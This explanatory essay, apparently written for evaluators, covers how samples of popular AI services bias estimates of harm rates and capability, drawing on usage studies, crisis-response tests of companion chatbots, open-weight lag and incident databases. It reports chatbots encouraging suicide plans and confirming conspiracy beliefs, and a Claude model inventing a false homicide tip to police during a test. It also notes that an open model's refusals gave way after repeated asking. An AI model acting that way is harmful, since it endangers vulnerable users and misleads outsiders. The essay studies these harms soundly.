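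The ChatGPT figure comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025). They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, took one message from each, and had a language model assign it to one of 24 categories. The 0.4% is the share of messages in the games and role-play category. Another 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection. The classifier could see up to ten earlier messages. David Deming, one of the researchers, explains on the blog forklightning that this was a compromise, because single messages often lack context but many people use one long conversation for many different topics.

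In their study of OpenRouter, Aubakirova and colleagues used a Google text classifier, which the platform applies to about 0.25% of prompts and responses. The sample includes only customers who agreed to share data for a discount, and the category data begin in May 2025.

The categories differ because OpenRouter's role-play category includes adult content and creative dialogue as well as role-playing games, while Chatterji and colleagues count fiction writing separately. But this difference can't explain most of the gap. Fiction was the least common of ChatGPT's five types of writing request. Translation was more common and made up 4.5% of messages, according to Deming, so adding all the fiction to games and role-play would bring the total to less than 5%.

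The units differ too, and counting tokens gives long messages more weight. For 5% of messages to account for 52% of tokens, those messages would have to be about 20 times as long as the others. That seems unlikely, because programming requests were the longest on OpenRouter and requests in other categories were much shorter. Role-play's lead over programming would probably be even larger if measured in requests.

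The remaining difference is in who the studies covered, and this is the weakest part of the comparison. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18, people who weren't logged in, business accounts, deleted conversations, and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training. Much of the role-play may come from teenagers and from people who delete those conversations. OpenRouter's customers include developers, so a few popular role-play apps could account for much of its traffic. The 52% figure also covers only open-weight models. Across all models on the platform, programming had passed half of all tokens by late 2025, and closed models were handling about 42% of the role-play.

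I think role-play is much more common in some parts of the market than on ChatGPT, but I wouldn't put a number on the difference. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even at 0.4%, roughly 10 million a day would have been games or role-play. OpenAI could study these in detail if it sampled them deliberately, but an outside auditor given 10,000 random messages would find about 40.

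### Harm rates by topic within one service

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a single large service, Anthropic's Claude.ai, that harm varies with purpose. The study looked for conversations that could "disempower" users by leading them to believe false things, adopt value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, the AI confirmed users' beliefs that a conspiracy was targeting them. In another, it wrote romantic messages that people sent and then regretted.

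The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. That is accurate enough for broad comparisons, but the exact rates remain uncertain.

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user.

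The rates varied much more by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with about 5% on health and less than 1% on software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, which kept the overall rate down. If another service had the same rate for each topic but half its conversations were about relationships and lifestyle, its overall rate would be at least 4%. Its users might also be more vulnerable than Claude's, and Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential rose with vulnerability.

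Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between providers because models with different personalities respond differently to the same request and attract different users, who make different requests. The study has no data from other providers to test this, but its classification prompts are public, so another company could run them on its own logs.

Readers could easily forget this warning when they see the researchers' own estimate. To illustrate the scale of the problem, the researchers apply Claude's rates to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and get about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The estimate holds only if the chatbot's users and answers resemble Claude's.

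### Direct comparisons between products

A few researchers have tested large general assistants and smaller, specialised products with the same scripts. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 25 of the most visited consumer chatbots, including 10 general assistants and 15 companions. A researcher posed as a teenager in three situations, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced which answers.

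| Result | General assistants (30 conversations) | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the user to specific help | 73.3% | 11.1% |

One chatbot responded to the sexual assault case by suggesting that the teenager's own actions had attracted unwanted attention, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*.

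Brewster and colleagues compared types of product that also differed in size, so their results don't prove that smaller chatbots are more dangerous. The general assistants had a median of 152 million visits a month and the companions 1.8 million. (The article's text mentions 9.6 million visits in a sentence about companions, but its table shows that this is the median for all 25 chatbots.) The two groups overlapped, since roughly a quarter of the companions had more than 20 million visits and roughly a quarter of the general assistants had fewer than 13 million. Comparing chatbots of similar size would have helped to separate the effect of size from that of product type, but the article reports results only by type.

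The study's statistical tests treat the 75 conversations as independent, although each chatbot contributed three, so the evidence is closer to a comparison of 15 products with 10. The difference is large enough that I doubt this changes the conclusion about product type. The researchers also chose the most visited chatbots, so the results don't cover companion apps with a few thousand users.

A larger test further weakens the case for size as the explanation. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulated conversations with six products. A language model played six characters, from a teenager to an elderly widow, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. Another model, GPT-5.4, flagged harmful chatbot behaviour, such as encouraging the plan or discouraging contact with other people. The table gives the share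 of conversations with at least five flags.

| Product | Type | At least five harmful flags |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | Companion | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | Companion | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | Companion | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | General | 82.5% |
| Replika | Companion | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General | 10.0% |

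Grok did about as badly as the companions, even though it is a widely used general assistant that had 17.8% of the US chatbot market in January 2026. Among the companions, Character.AI reported more than 20 million monthly users by 2024. Replika had about 542,000, according to *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), but did slightly better. If small size caused the harm, Replika should have done worst.

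Product type doesn't fully explain the results either, since Grok is a general assistant. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether the failures come from training, hidden instructions, product design or something else. They also used a single AI judge, made by the company whose GPT-5.5 was among the safest products, and suggest repeating the test with judges from other providers.

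Their results also cast doubt on one of Brewster and colleagues' measures, whether a system recognises an emergency. Grok fully recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations but still behaved harmfully in most of them, so recognition is a poor indicator of a safe response.

Averages by product type can also hide large differences between individual products. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* tested ten general, companion and mental health bots with six harmful or unwise proposals each, such as dropping out of school. The bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals. Four bots endorsed at least half of theirs, accounting for at least 12 of the 19. An evaluator who tested only the other six would have seen at most 7 endorsements in 36 proposals.

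These tests measure how often a chatbot responds badly once a user is in crisis. The harm rate per conversation also depends on how often users are in crisis, which the tests don't measure. In Brewster and colleagues' study, inappropriate responses were almost five times as common among the companions. If crises also came up three times as often in conversations with companions, the companions would give about 14 times as many bad responses per conversation.

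The tests also leave out most small deployments. Researchers have tested companion and therapy bots because of lawsuits and reported deaths, but nobody has a similar reason to test a vet's appointment bot, so most evidence on niche products comes from ones people already suspected. That evidence supports the claim that some smaller products handle crises much worse than the leading assistants do, but not that small deployments are worse in general.

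### Compare like with like before blaming size

If harm rates differ between the largest deployments and smaller ones, an estimate based only on the largest will be biased, whatever causes the difference. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the estimate is wrong can stop after finding a difference. The cause matters to anyone who wants to apply the result to untested deployments or decide which operators need stricter rules.

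In the invented market, the small chatbots have ten times the harm rate of the large ones, 200 per million conversations against 20. Suppose that, at chatbots of every size, companionship conversations cause 210 harms per million and all other conversations cause 10. If companionship makes up 5% of conversations at the large chatbots and 95% at the small ones, the overall rates are exactly 20 and 200. In that case size has no effect of its own, and a rule aimed at small operators would burden the vet while not covering companionship on the largest services.

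The following procedure separates these explanations as far as the data allow.

1. Group deployments, or better still conversations, by purpose, and compare large and small deployments within each group. Character.AI and Replika can be compared in this way. If every deployment with some purpose is small, the data can't separate size from purpose for that group.
2. Match the users. In a scripted test, this means using the same characters everywhere, as Liao and colleagues did. In logs, it means comparing teenagers with teenagers and people in distress with people in distress.
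3. Run the tests at about the same time, on the product that the public uses, and record the model version. Newer chatbots respond much better than older ones to explicit statements about suicide, according to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, so a small operator may look worse simply because it hasn't updated its model.
4. Record the safeguards, including filters, age checks, referrals to crisis services, human review and safety staff. Compare the rates with and without matching on these. Small operators may lack safeguards because they are small, so matching on safeguards can remove part of the real effect of size. The unmatched comparison shows how much worse small deployments are for the same purpose and users, and the matched one shows how much of that gap remains when their safeguards are equally good.
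5. Attribute to size only the gap that remains after matching on purpose, users and model version, and report how many deployments it rests on. A thousand conversations with two small chatbots are still evidence about two small chatbots.

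## Check what the sample says about capability

Evaluators also use samples of the most popular services to judge AI's capability. A question about capability may concern the most capable system in existence, the AI that a typical user has, or the AI that people can use without a provider's supervision. If an evaluator tests the flagship model behind the most popular chatbot, the score is probably too low for a defence ministry worried about the best system anywhere. It is probably too high for a school that wants to know what its pupils' free accounts can do. For a bank worried about criminals who run AI on their own servers, the score roughly indicates what those criminals will have in several months.

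### The best score is a lower limit

Testing another system can raise the best score in a sample but can't lower it. The best score in the sample is therefore no higher than the best score anywhere, provided that luck or leaked test questions haven't inflated it. A random sample would usually have a lower best score than a sample of the largest deployments, because it would probably miss the few most capable systems. But popularity is also a poor guide to capability, since the most capable model may have no users outside the company that built it.

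In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). An evaluator who tested every AI product on sale that week would have had no score for this model. The manuscripts are also a poor guide to the model's ordinary performance. It received about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them.

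Other models are available to only a few users. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations but not to the public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was still able to test it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 account for some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began such tests in 2023. A sample chosen by number of users would have left out Mythos Preview, even though its existence was public knowledge.

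Public rankings have the same gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, and warns that leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its May 2026 table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no overall score.

An evaluator who can test only public systems can safely report that at least one system could do a task by a certain date. The claim "No AI can do this yet" is much stronger and requires evidence from inside the companies that develop AI. Government testers such as CAISI get some of that evidence before models are released, but only for the models that companies submit.

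### What a typical user gets

The name of a popular service doesn't show which model answers, because the provider may give free users a smaller model or switch them to one after a certain number of messages. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.4 at 156.1, its Mini version at 148.7 and its Nano version at 146.2. The 7.4-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Mini is almost as large as the 8-point average gap that Epoch AI found between the best closed and the best open-weight models in early 2026. The uncertainty intervals around these scores are about ten points wide, so the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mini is only a rough estimate.

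A model's capability also depends on its settings. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A user on a quick default setting gets less of that benefit. Epoch AI's index doesn't measure the difference because it gives each model a single score. GPT-5.5, for example, has a score of 158.2 at both low and extra-high reasoning effort.

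A cybersecurity result gives some idea of how much the token budget can matter. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours, meaning it succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. When the testers reran its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. Some of that increase may come just from the second try, since they reran only the failures. But a person whose plan cuts off long tasks will see performance closer to the lower figure.

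Models that act as agents run inside a *scaffold*, software that lets them use tools and work through many steps. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) compared two scaffolds on a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. Switching from one scaffold to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, substantially raised accuracy for one version of Claude Opus and lowered it for another. An evaluator therefore can't apply the same correction for tools to every model.

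Then there is hosting. In the May 2026 study by Li and colleagues, hosts' prices for popular open-weight models were mostly within 5% of the developer's own, but performance varied much more. For DeepSeek-V3.2, sending each request to a well-chosen host instead of DeepSeek's own service raised the average speed by about 90%, over roughly a million requests. Some hosts gave slow responses to fewer than 0.3% of calls, while others approached 5%. That second comparison covers each host's whole traffic, so part of the difference may come from which models people used there. (Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which supplied the data, and they disclose the conflict of interest.)

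The study didn't grade answers, and differences in speed aren't differences in capability. But some of the differences it found would still change a test score. A host that accepts less text can't do a task that requires reading a long contract, however good the model is. Li and colleagues also found hosts that reported success but returned an empty response, which an automated test may mark as a wrong answer.

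Something similar happened in HELM, a well-known benchmark suite that Stanford researchers maintain. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 of its tests and compared the answers one by one. On one reasoning test, the official records for a model called Pythia contained empty answers, all scored zero. The rerun produced real answers with low but nonzero scores. Batzner and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model was served, not to the model itself.

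The invented market shows how these errors can add up. Suppose the flagship models of the five large chatbots solve 80% of a set of test problems, but 90% of those chatbots' conversations run on free models that solve 50%. Suppose also that the other 995 chatbots, with a fifth of all conversations, solve 40%. Weighted by use, the rate is

$$0.08\times 80 + 0.72\times 50 + 0.20\times 40 = 50.4\%.$$

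An evaluator who tests only the flagships reports 80%. Testing the free models too, and weighting by use, lowers the figure for the large chatbots to 53%. In this example, nearly all the error comes from testing only the flagship versions of the large chatbots, so the evaluator can fix it without finding any small chatbots. To do so, the evaluator should test the public product on its default settings and note the host.

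### What people can run without a provider

Someone who runs an open-weight model privately avoids any provider's logs, filters and bans. A sample of the most-used services contains mostly closed models, so to infer from it what this person could do, evaluators must estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones in capability.

Several groups have estimated in 2026 how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) took the score of the best open-weight model on 3 December and looked up when a public closed model first reached it. Epoch AI made a similar comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May and averaged the results. AISI ran its own hacking tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the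 length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Many benchmarks combined | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | July | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | September | Visual reasoning | About 7 |
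| Barry | October | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December | Many benchmarks combined | 3 |

The three-month lag in the last row is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind.

Some of the spread comes from how the lag is measured. A lag counted to the current date grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, though the model hadn't changed. AISI compares release dates, so its figure excludes the time since the release.

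The measured lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times on resampled benchmark data, and counted an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under this lenient test, the average lag is four months. It rises to six months if the open-weight model's best estimate must be higher than the closed model's.

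The choice of benchmark may matter even more. *How far behind are open models* compared eight private benchmarks, whose questions aren't public, with nine public ones. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. A plausible explanation, which Epoch AI gives, is that developers of open-weight models tune them harder to do well on public tests. If so, the shorter lags in the table understate how far behind open models are.

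The lag can also differ between skills in the same model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, a lag of about six months, but that its cyber skills matched those of a closed model from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

### From a lag to a dated range

A lag turns results for closed models into a range for models outside the sample. Let $F(t)$ be the score of the best public closed model on date $t$, and suppose the lag lies between $L_{min}$ and $L_{max}$. The best open-weight score $O(t)$ then satisfies

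$$F(t-L_{max}) \le O(t) \le F(t-L_{min}).$$

A lag of 3 to 10 months covers both the December estimate and the private benchmarks. With that lag, open-weight models on 3 December 2026 were about as capable as the closed leaders were at some point between early February and early September. The evaluator can then look up what the closed leaders could do at each end of that period.

On cyber, this range contains the April jump, so a bank can't use it to determine whether criminals already have something like Mythos Preview. AISI likewise says its own July figure doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps. Direct tests are much better here. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's model in July, around the time its weights were due to become public, and found it significantly below the most recent frontier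 models. In one simulated network attack, the average attempt got to step 11 with GLM-5.2, step 17 with Kimi K3 and step 28.5 with the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The steps aren't equally hard, so these scores don't show that Kimi K3 is 60% as capable as the leading American models. But a single release moved open-weight models well beyond GLM-5.2's result about a month after GLM-5.2 came out, so an evaluator should date any statement about open-weight models.

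Further training and better tools later raise the upper end of the range. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, it said the model used the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Others can also train the published weights further, though few have Z.ai's resources. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

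The GPT-5.3 Codex result suggests how large such adjustments could be. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. Codex's increase from 3.1 to 10.5 hours is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at that rate. The same paper put the open-weight model GLM-5 only 5.7 months behind the closed leaders, so an open-weight model with a large budget might match a newer closed model with a small one. However, Codex is a closed model, and some open-weight models may gain less.

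A small budget limits capability less than one might expect. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. One attempt with Claude therefore costs as much as about 45 with DeepSeek. Running a model privately costs a different amount, and someone with only a home computer has to use a smaller model. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year.

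If fine-tuning and tools are worth up to $g$ months, the upper end of the range becomes $F(t-L_{min}+g)$. Assuming $g$ is two months, the range in the example ends in early November instead of early September. The lower end does not change, because some users will run the model as they downloaded it.

Capability scores also leave out refusals. A closed model may be able to write an exploit while its provider blocks the request. AISI met little resistance when it tested recent open-weight models, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply. For some dangerous tasks, a person with a private copy of an open model may therefore get more help than a customer of a more capable closed model. Casper and colleagues add that a developer can withdraw or patch a closed model after discovering a hazard, but has no reliable way to stop people using copies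 of an open one.

### Selection in the evaluation record

Evaluators often rely on published scores instead of running new tests, but those scores are a selected sample too. *Every Eval Ever* is an attempt to gather them in one format. By 4 May 2026, its database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

The records for 81% of the runs omit the service testers used to reach the model, and another 18% mark it as unknown. For about 99% of runs, a reader can't check whether a low score came from the model or from its host. Reporting varies by format, and if each of the 31 formats counts equally, the service is recorded 27% of the time. Records from alphaXiv, a site built around research papers, make up 71% of the runs, so much of the gap probably reflects what papers leave out.

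Missing details of this kind can hide large differences. Batzner and colleagues cite two published scores, 63.7 and 48.8, for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. The testers had used different evaluation software.

The record also leans towards a few developers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems on the published list. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each appear twice under different spellings, so there are really 22 systems.) OpenAI's GPT-4o had 4,443 runs, nearly four times as many as the next model. Even so, the 25 most-tested entries account for only about 8% of all runs, and thousands of obscure models have at least one result. The database covers models far better than the applications built on them.

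Leaderboards can add their own bias. Chatbot Arena lets anyone enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, then ranks models by these votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that a handful of providers could test several versions of a model and withdraw scores they didn't like. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before releasing Llama 4.

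Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 equal versions and normally distributed errors, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high, or about 20 points if each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score may therefore not even be a valid lower limit on the best capability anywhere.

Votes were also unevenly spread. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. They found that the site showed closed models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. Fewer votes make an open model's rating less precise but don't by themselves make it too low. The bias comes from what developers do with the data. In one experiment, training with a limited amount of extra Arena data improved results by up to 112% in relative terms on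 ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts. The experiment didn't measure the effect on the live ranking, but it shows how much a model can learn about one site's questions.

LMArena, which ran the site, disputed the analysis. It said that any provider could submit models, that it wasn't unfair if some submitted more than others, and that it published scores only for released models. This answers part of the criticism. If a released model's rating uses only votes cast after its release, lucky results in private testing don't inflate it. But the provider can still choose the variant that Arena voters like best, and voters' taste isn't the same as general ability.

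The 2025 figures date from when the Arena ranked an earlier generation of models, so they don't show how uneven its sampling is today. Critics still rely on them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026) cites them to argue that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models handle long and consequential tasks. To judge a current ranking, an evaluator would need the number of private variants each provider tested, the votes each model received, and the dates models were removed.

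## Turn incident reports into rates

To calculate a harm rate, an evaluator needs a count of harms and a measure of exposure. For most deployments, the only public counts come from databases of AI incidents. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), where volunteers submit mostly news stories, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news reports automatically. In 2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

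A raw count mixes up three quantities. Let $x$ be a group's exposure, $r$ its harm rate and $q$ its inclusion probability, here the chance that a harm ends up in the database. The expected number of reports is

$$n = x\,r\,q.$$

The number of incident reports about a chatbot can double because twice as many people use it, it has become twice as harmful, or journalists have become twice as likely to write about it. Dividing the count by exposure gives $rq$, the rate of harm $r$ multiplied by the probability $q$ that an incident is included in the count. Reports per conversation are therefore a fair comparison between large and small deployments only if $q$ is the same for both, and it probably isn't.

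### Six stages between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass through to enter a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The operator's size can affect all of them.

*Detection* requires someone who can notice the harm. At a very large service, a fault that affects one user in a million may produce hundreds of complaints. At a companion app without safety staff, the only person able to notice the harm may be the user in distress.

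*Attribution* means recognising the harm as an AI failure. People who get bad advice from ChatGPT know it came from an AI, but a tenant turned down by a letting agent's screening tool may never learn that the tool exists. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) looked at AIID incidents that harmed people who hadn't chosen to use the AI system, such as job applicants. The developer was unknown in 32% of them. This figure covers only incidents that reached the database.

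*Recording* requires someone to create a record that survives, which is less likely at a small operator without logs. Publicity can make up for missing evidence. When pupils at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated fake nudes of classmates, the police recovered no images, but the parents' protests made the incident one of the best-documented in the AIID.

At the *disclosure* stage, the record has to reach someone who will report it. Companies rarely report incidents voluntarily. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33. Most reporting is done by journalists and lawyers, who both have reasons to prefer large operators. Journalists' readers are more likely to know the name, and lawyers can expect the company to be able to pay damages.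 Legal reporting duties also fall mainly on large developers. However, large companies have more to lose from bad publicity and more lawyers to help them avoid it, so some of their incidents may stay hidden when a small firm's would become public.

*Capture* depends on how a database finds its material. By 2026, the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors read an article about an incident and send it in, so the story has to appear somewhere they read. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that the *Guardian*, the *Verge* and the *New York Times* were the AIID's most common sources as of May 2024. Four people had submitted about half of the incidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to customers of a pharmacy chain in Brazil, the incident has little chance of entering the database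 this way, even if a local paper covers it.

The last stage, *scope*, can exclude harms from large deployments. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that the AIID defines an incident as a single event, so harms that build up gradually rarely qualify. For example, if a popular chatbot made millions of students slightly worse at writing, the harm would be hard to record as an incident because it would have no specific date.

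The chances multiply, so moderate differences at each stage produce a large difference overall. Suppose an incident at a large deployment has a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages and one at a small deployment has a 60% chance. The inclusion probabilities are $0.9^6$, or 53%, for the large deployment and $0.6^6$, or about 5%, for the small one. If both groups had the same harm rate, the large deployments would have about 11 times as many reports per conversation.

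Nobody has measured these probabilities by operator size. They probably also vary more by type of harm than the example allows. A fatal car crash leaves wreckage and a police report no matter who made the car, while bad advice from a chatbot may leave no evidence.

### Which companies appear in the databases

In the 657 AIID incidents that Agarwal and Nene examined, the companies named most often as deployers were Tesla (39 incidents), Facebook (36), Google (28), Amazon (21), OpenAI (20) and the robotaxi company Cruise (12). Together they made up 24% of the database. By March 2025 the AIID had grown to 962 incidents, and Richards and colleagues found a large technology company as developer or deployer in 35% of them. Tesla crashes were one of the typical cases, with 41 incidents.

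So a few companies are prominent in the AIID, but they don't account for most of its incidents. In another 9.4% of incidents, both the developer and the deployer were unknown, and 80% of these involved deepfakes. An evaluator who wants separate rates for large and small deployments can't place these incidents in either group.

Allmendinger and colleagues give a much higher figure for concentration, but it is easy to misread because it covers only part of their data. They combined three databases into 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, and could match 1,901 of them to filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the matched incidents, which is about 1,450 incidents, or 16% of the full set.

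The matching favours large companies because it includes an incident only if a company involved files annual reports with the SEC. This rule excludes 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents. Some of the excluded incidents involved large operators. OpenAI, for example, was left out because it was still private, but it had more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

The researchers warn that the databases depend on media coverage, miss unreported incidents and "overrepresent large, English-speaking AI actors". Richards and colleagues likewise say that incident data typically reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents occur. Their example is ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. It appears in seven incidents involving police forces, and they suspect this is partly because a few of the database's editors submitted many of the reports.

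An evaluator can't tell from these figures alone how strong the bias is. If large companies have 35% of the incidents, their incidents may be over-reported, or the companies may have more than 35% of the use and be unusually safe. To tell which, the evaluator would need to know each group's exposure. But no single unit of exposure makes sense for a database that mixes car crashes, deepfakes and chatbots, so the comparison is possible only for one kind of harm at a time.

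### Companies that look harder find more

A company's own records can fill some of the gaps left by the press, but they are biased too. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. A company with a hundred investigators may therefore report more banned accounts than one that never looks and so counts none, even if the first company's users behave better.

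Trout and colleagues faced this problem when they compared growth in incidents with growth in AI use from 2023 to 2025. Their incident index averaged AIID reports, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on banned accounts, content moderation and reports of child abuse material. It rose 3.8-fold, while a similar index of use rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

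The fall could mean that AI has become safer per use, but $q$ may also have changed. The researchers suspect that the press reports a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would exaggerate the fall. Better detection at the companies has the opposite effect. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports, for example, grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, almost as fast as the number of messages, which grew 5.8-fold. Reporting alone could explain the whole decline only if the share of incidents that enter the data had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level. That seems a large drop for two years, but the index has only three annual data points and mixes actual harms with attempts that the companies blocked.

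Searching for incidents can also be far easier for a large developer. In July 2026 Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found incidents dating back to April. A configuration error had connected Claude models to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the scale of the search, which works out to about one incident per 120 million transcripts. A small operator could hardly run such a search, and with far fewer transcripts it would probably find nothing.

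Another Anthropic test produced an incident that outsiders missed for months. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect. Its instructions prohibited destructive submissions and entering personal data, but not filling in forms.

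The police had a record of the tip, but their system had marked it as spam and nobody had read it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September and told the police in October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". But without the logs, the incident would probably never have been detected. An officer who read the tip could not have told from it that an AI wrote it. Businesses can also buy Haiku 4.5 and connect it to a browser, and one that kept no logs could cause a similar incident without ever finding out.

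The tip came from an internal test rather than a customer conversation, so it doesn't belong in a harm rate for Claude's public use. An evaluator could count it in a separate rate per test run, and should include it in any total of harm that AI systems cause to outsiders. A sample of public deployments, large or small, would miss it.

### A national estimate built on one company's figures

Mengesha and colleagues show how to estimate both harm and exposure when incident reports are too sparse. They asked in how many conversations an AI system encouraged, or failed to discourage, US users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. No public source had the answer, so they combined several partial ones.

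They began with ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of those users were in the United States. To include other chatbots, they divided the number of US users by OpenAI's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms. For January 2024, this gives $140 \times 0.18 / 0.75$, or about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots. By December 2025 the estimate was 243 million. That is more than two-thirds of the US population, so it makes sense only if someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts twice.

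OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to every chatbot in both years. They based the share of harmful responses on OpenAI's tests of its own models, assuming 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September (after the release of GPT-5), and 8% from October.

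The table follows the calculation for one week at each end of the period.

| Step | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly US users of all chatbots | 34 million | 243 million |
| With signs of suicidal planning or intent (0.15%) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
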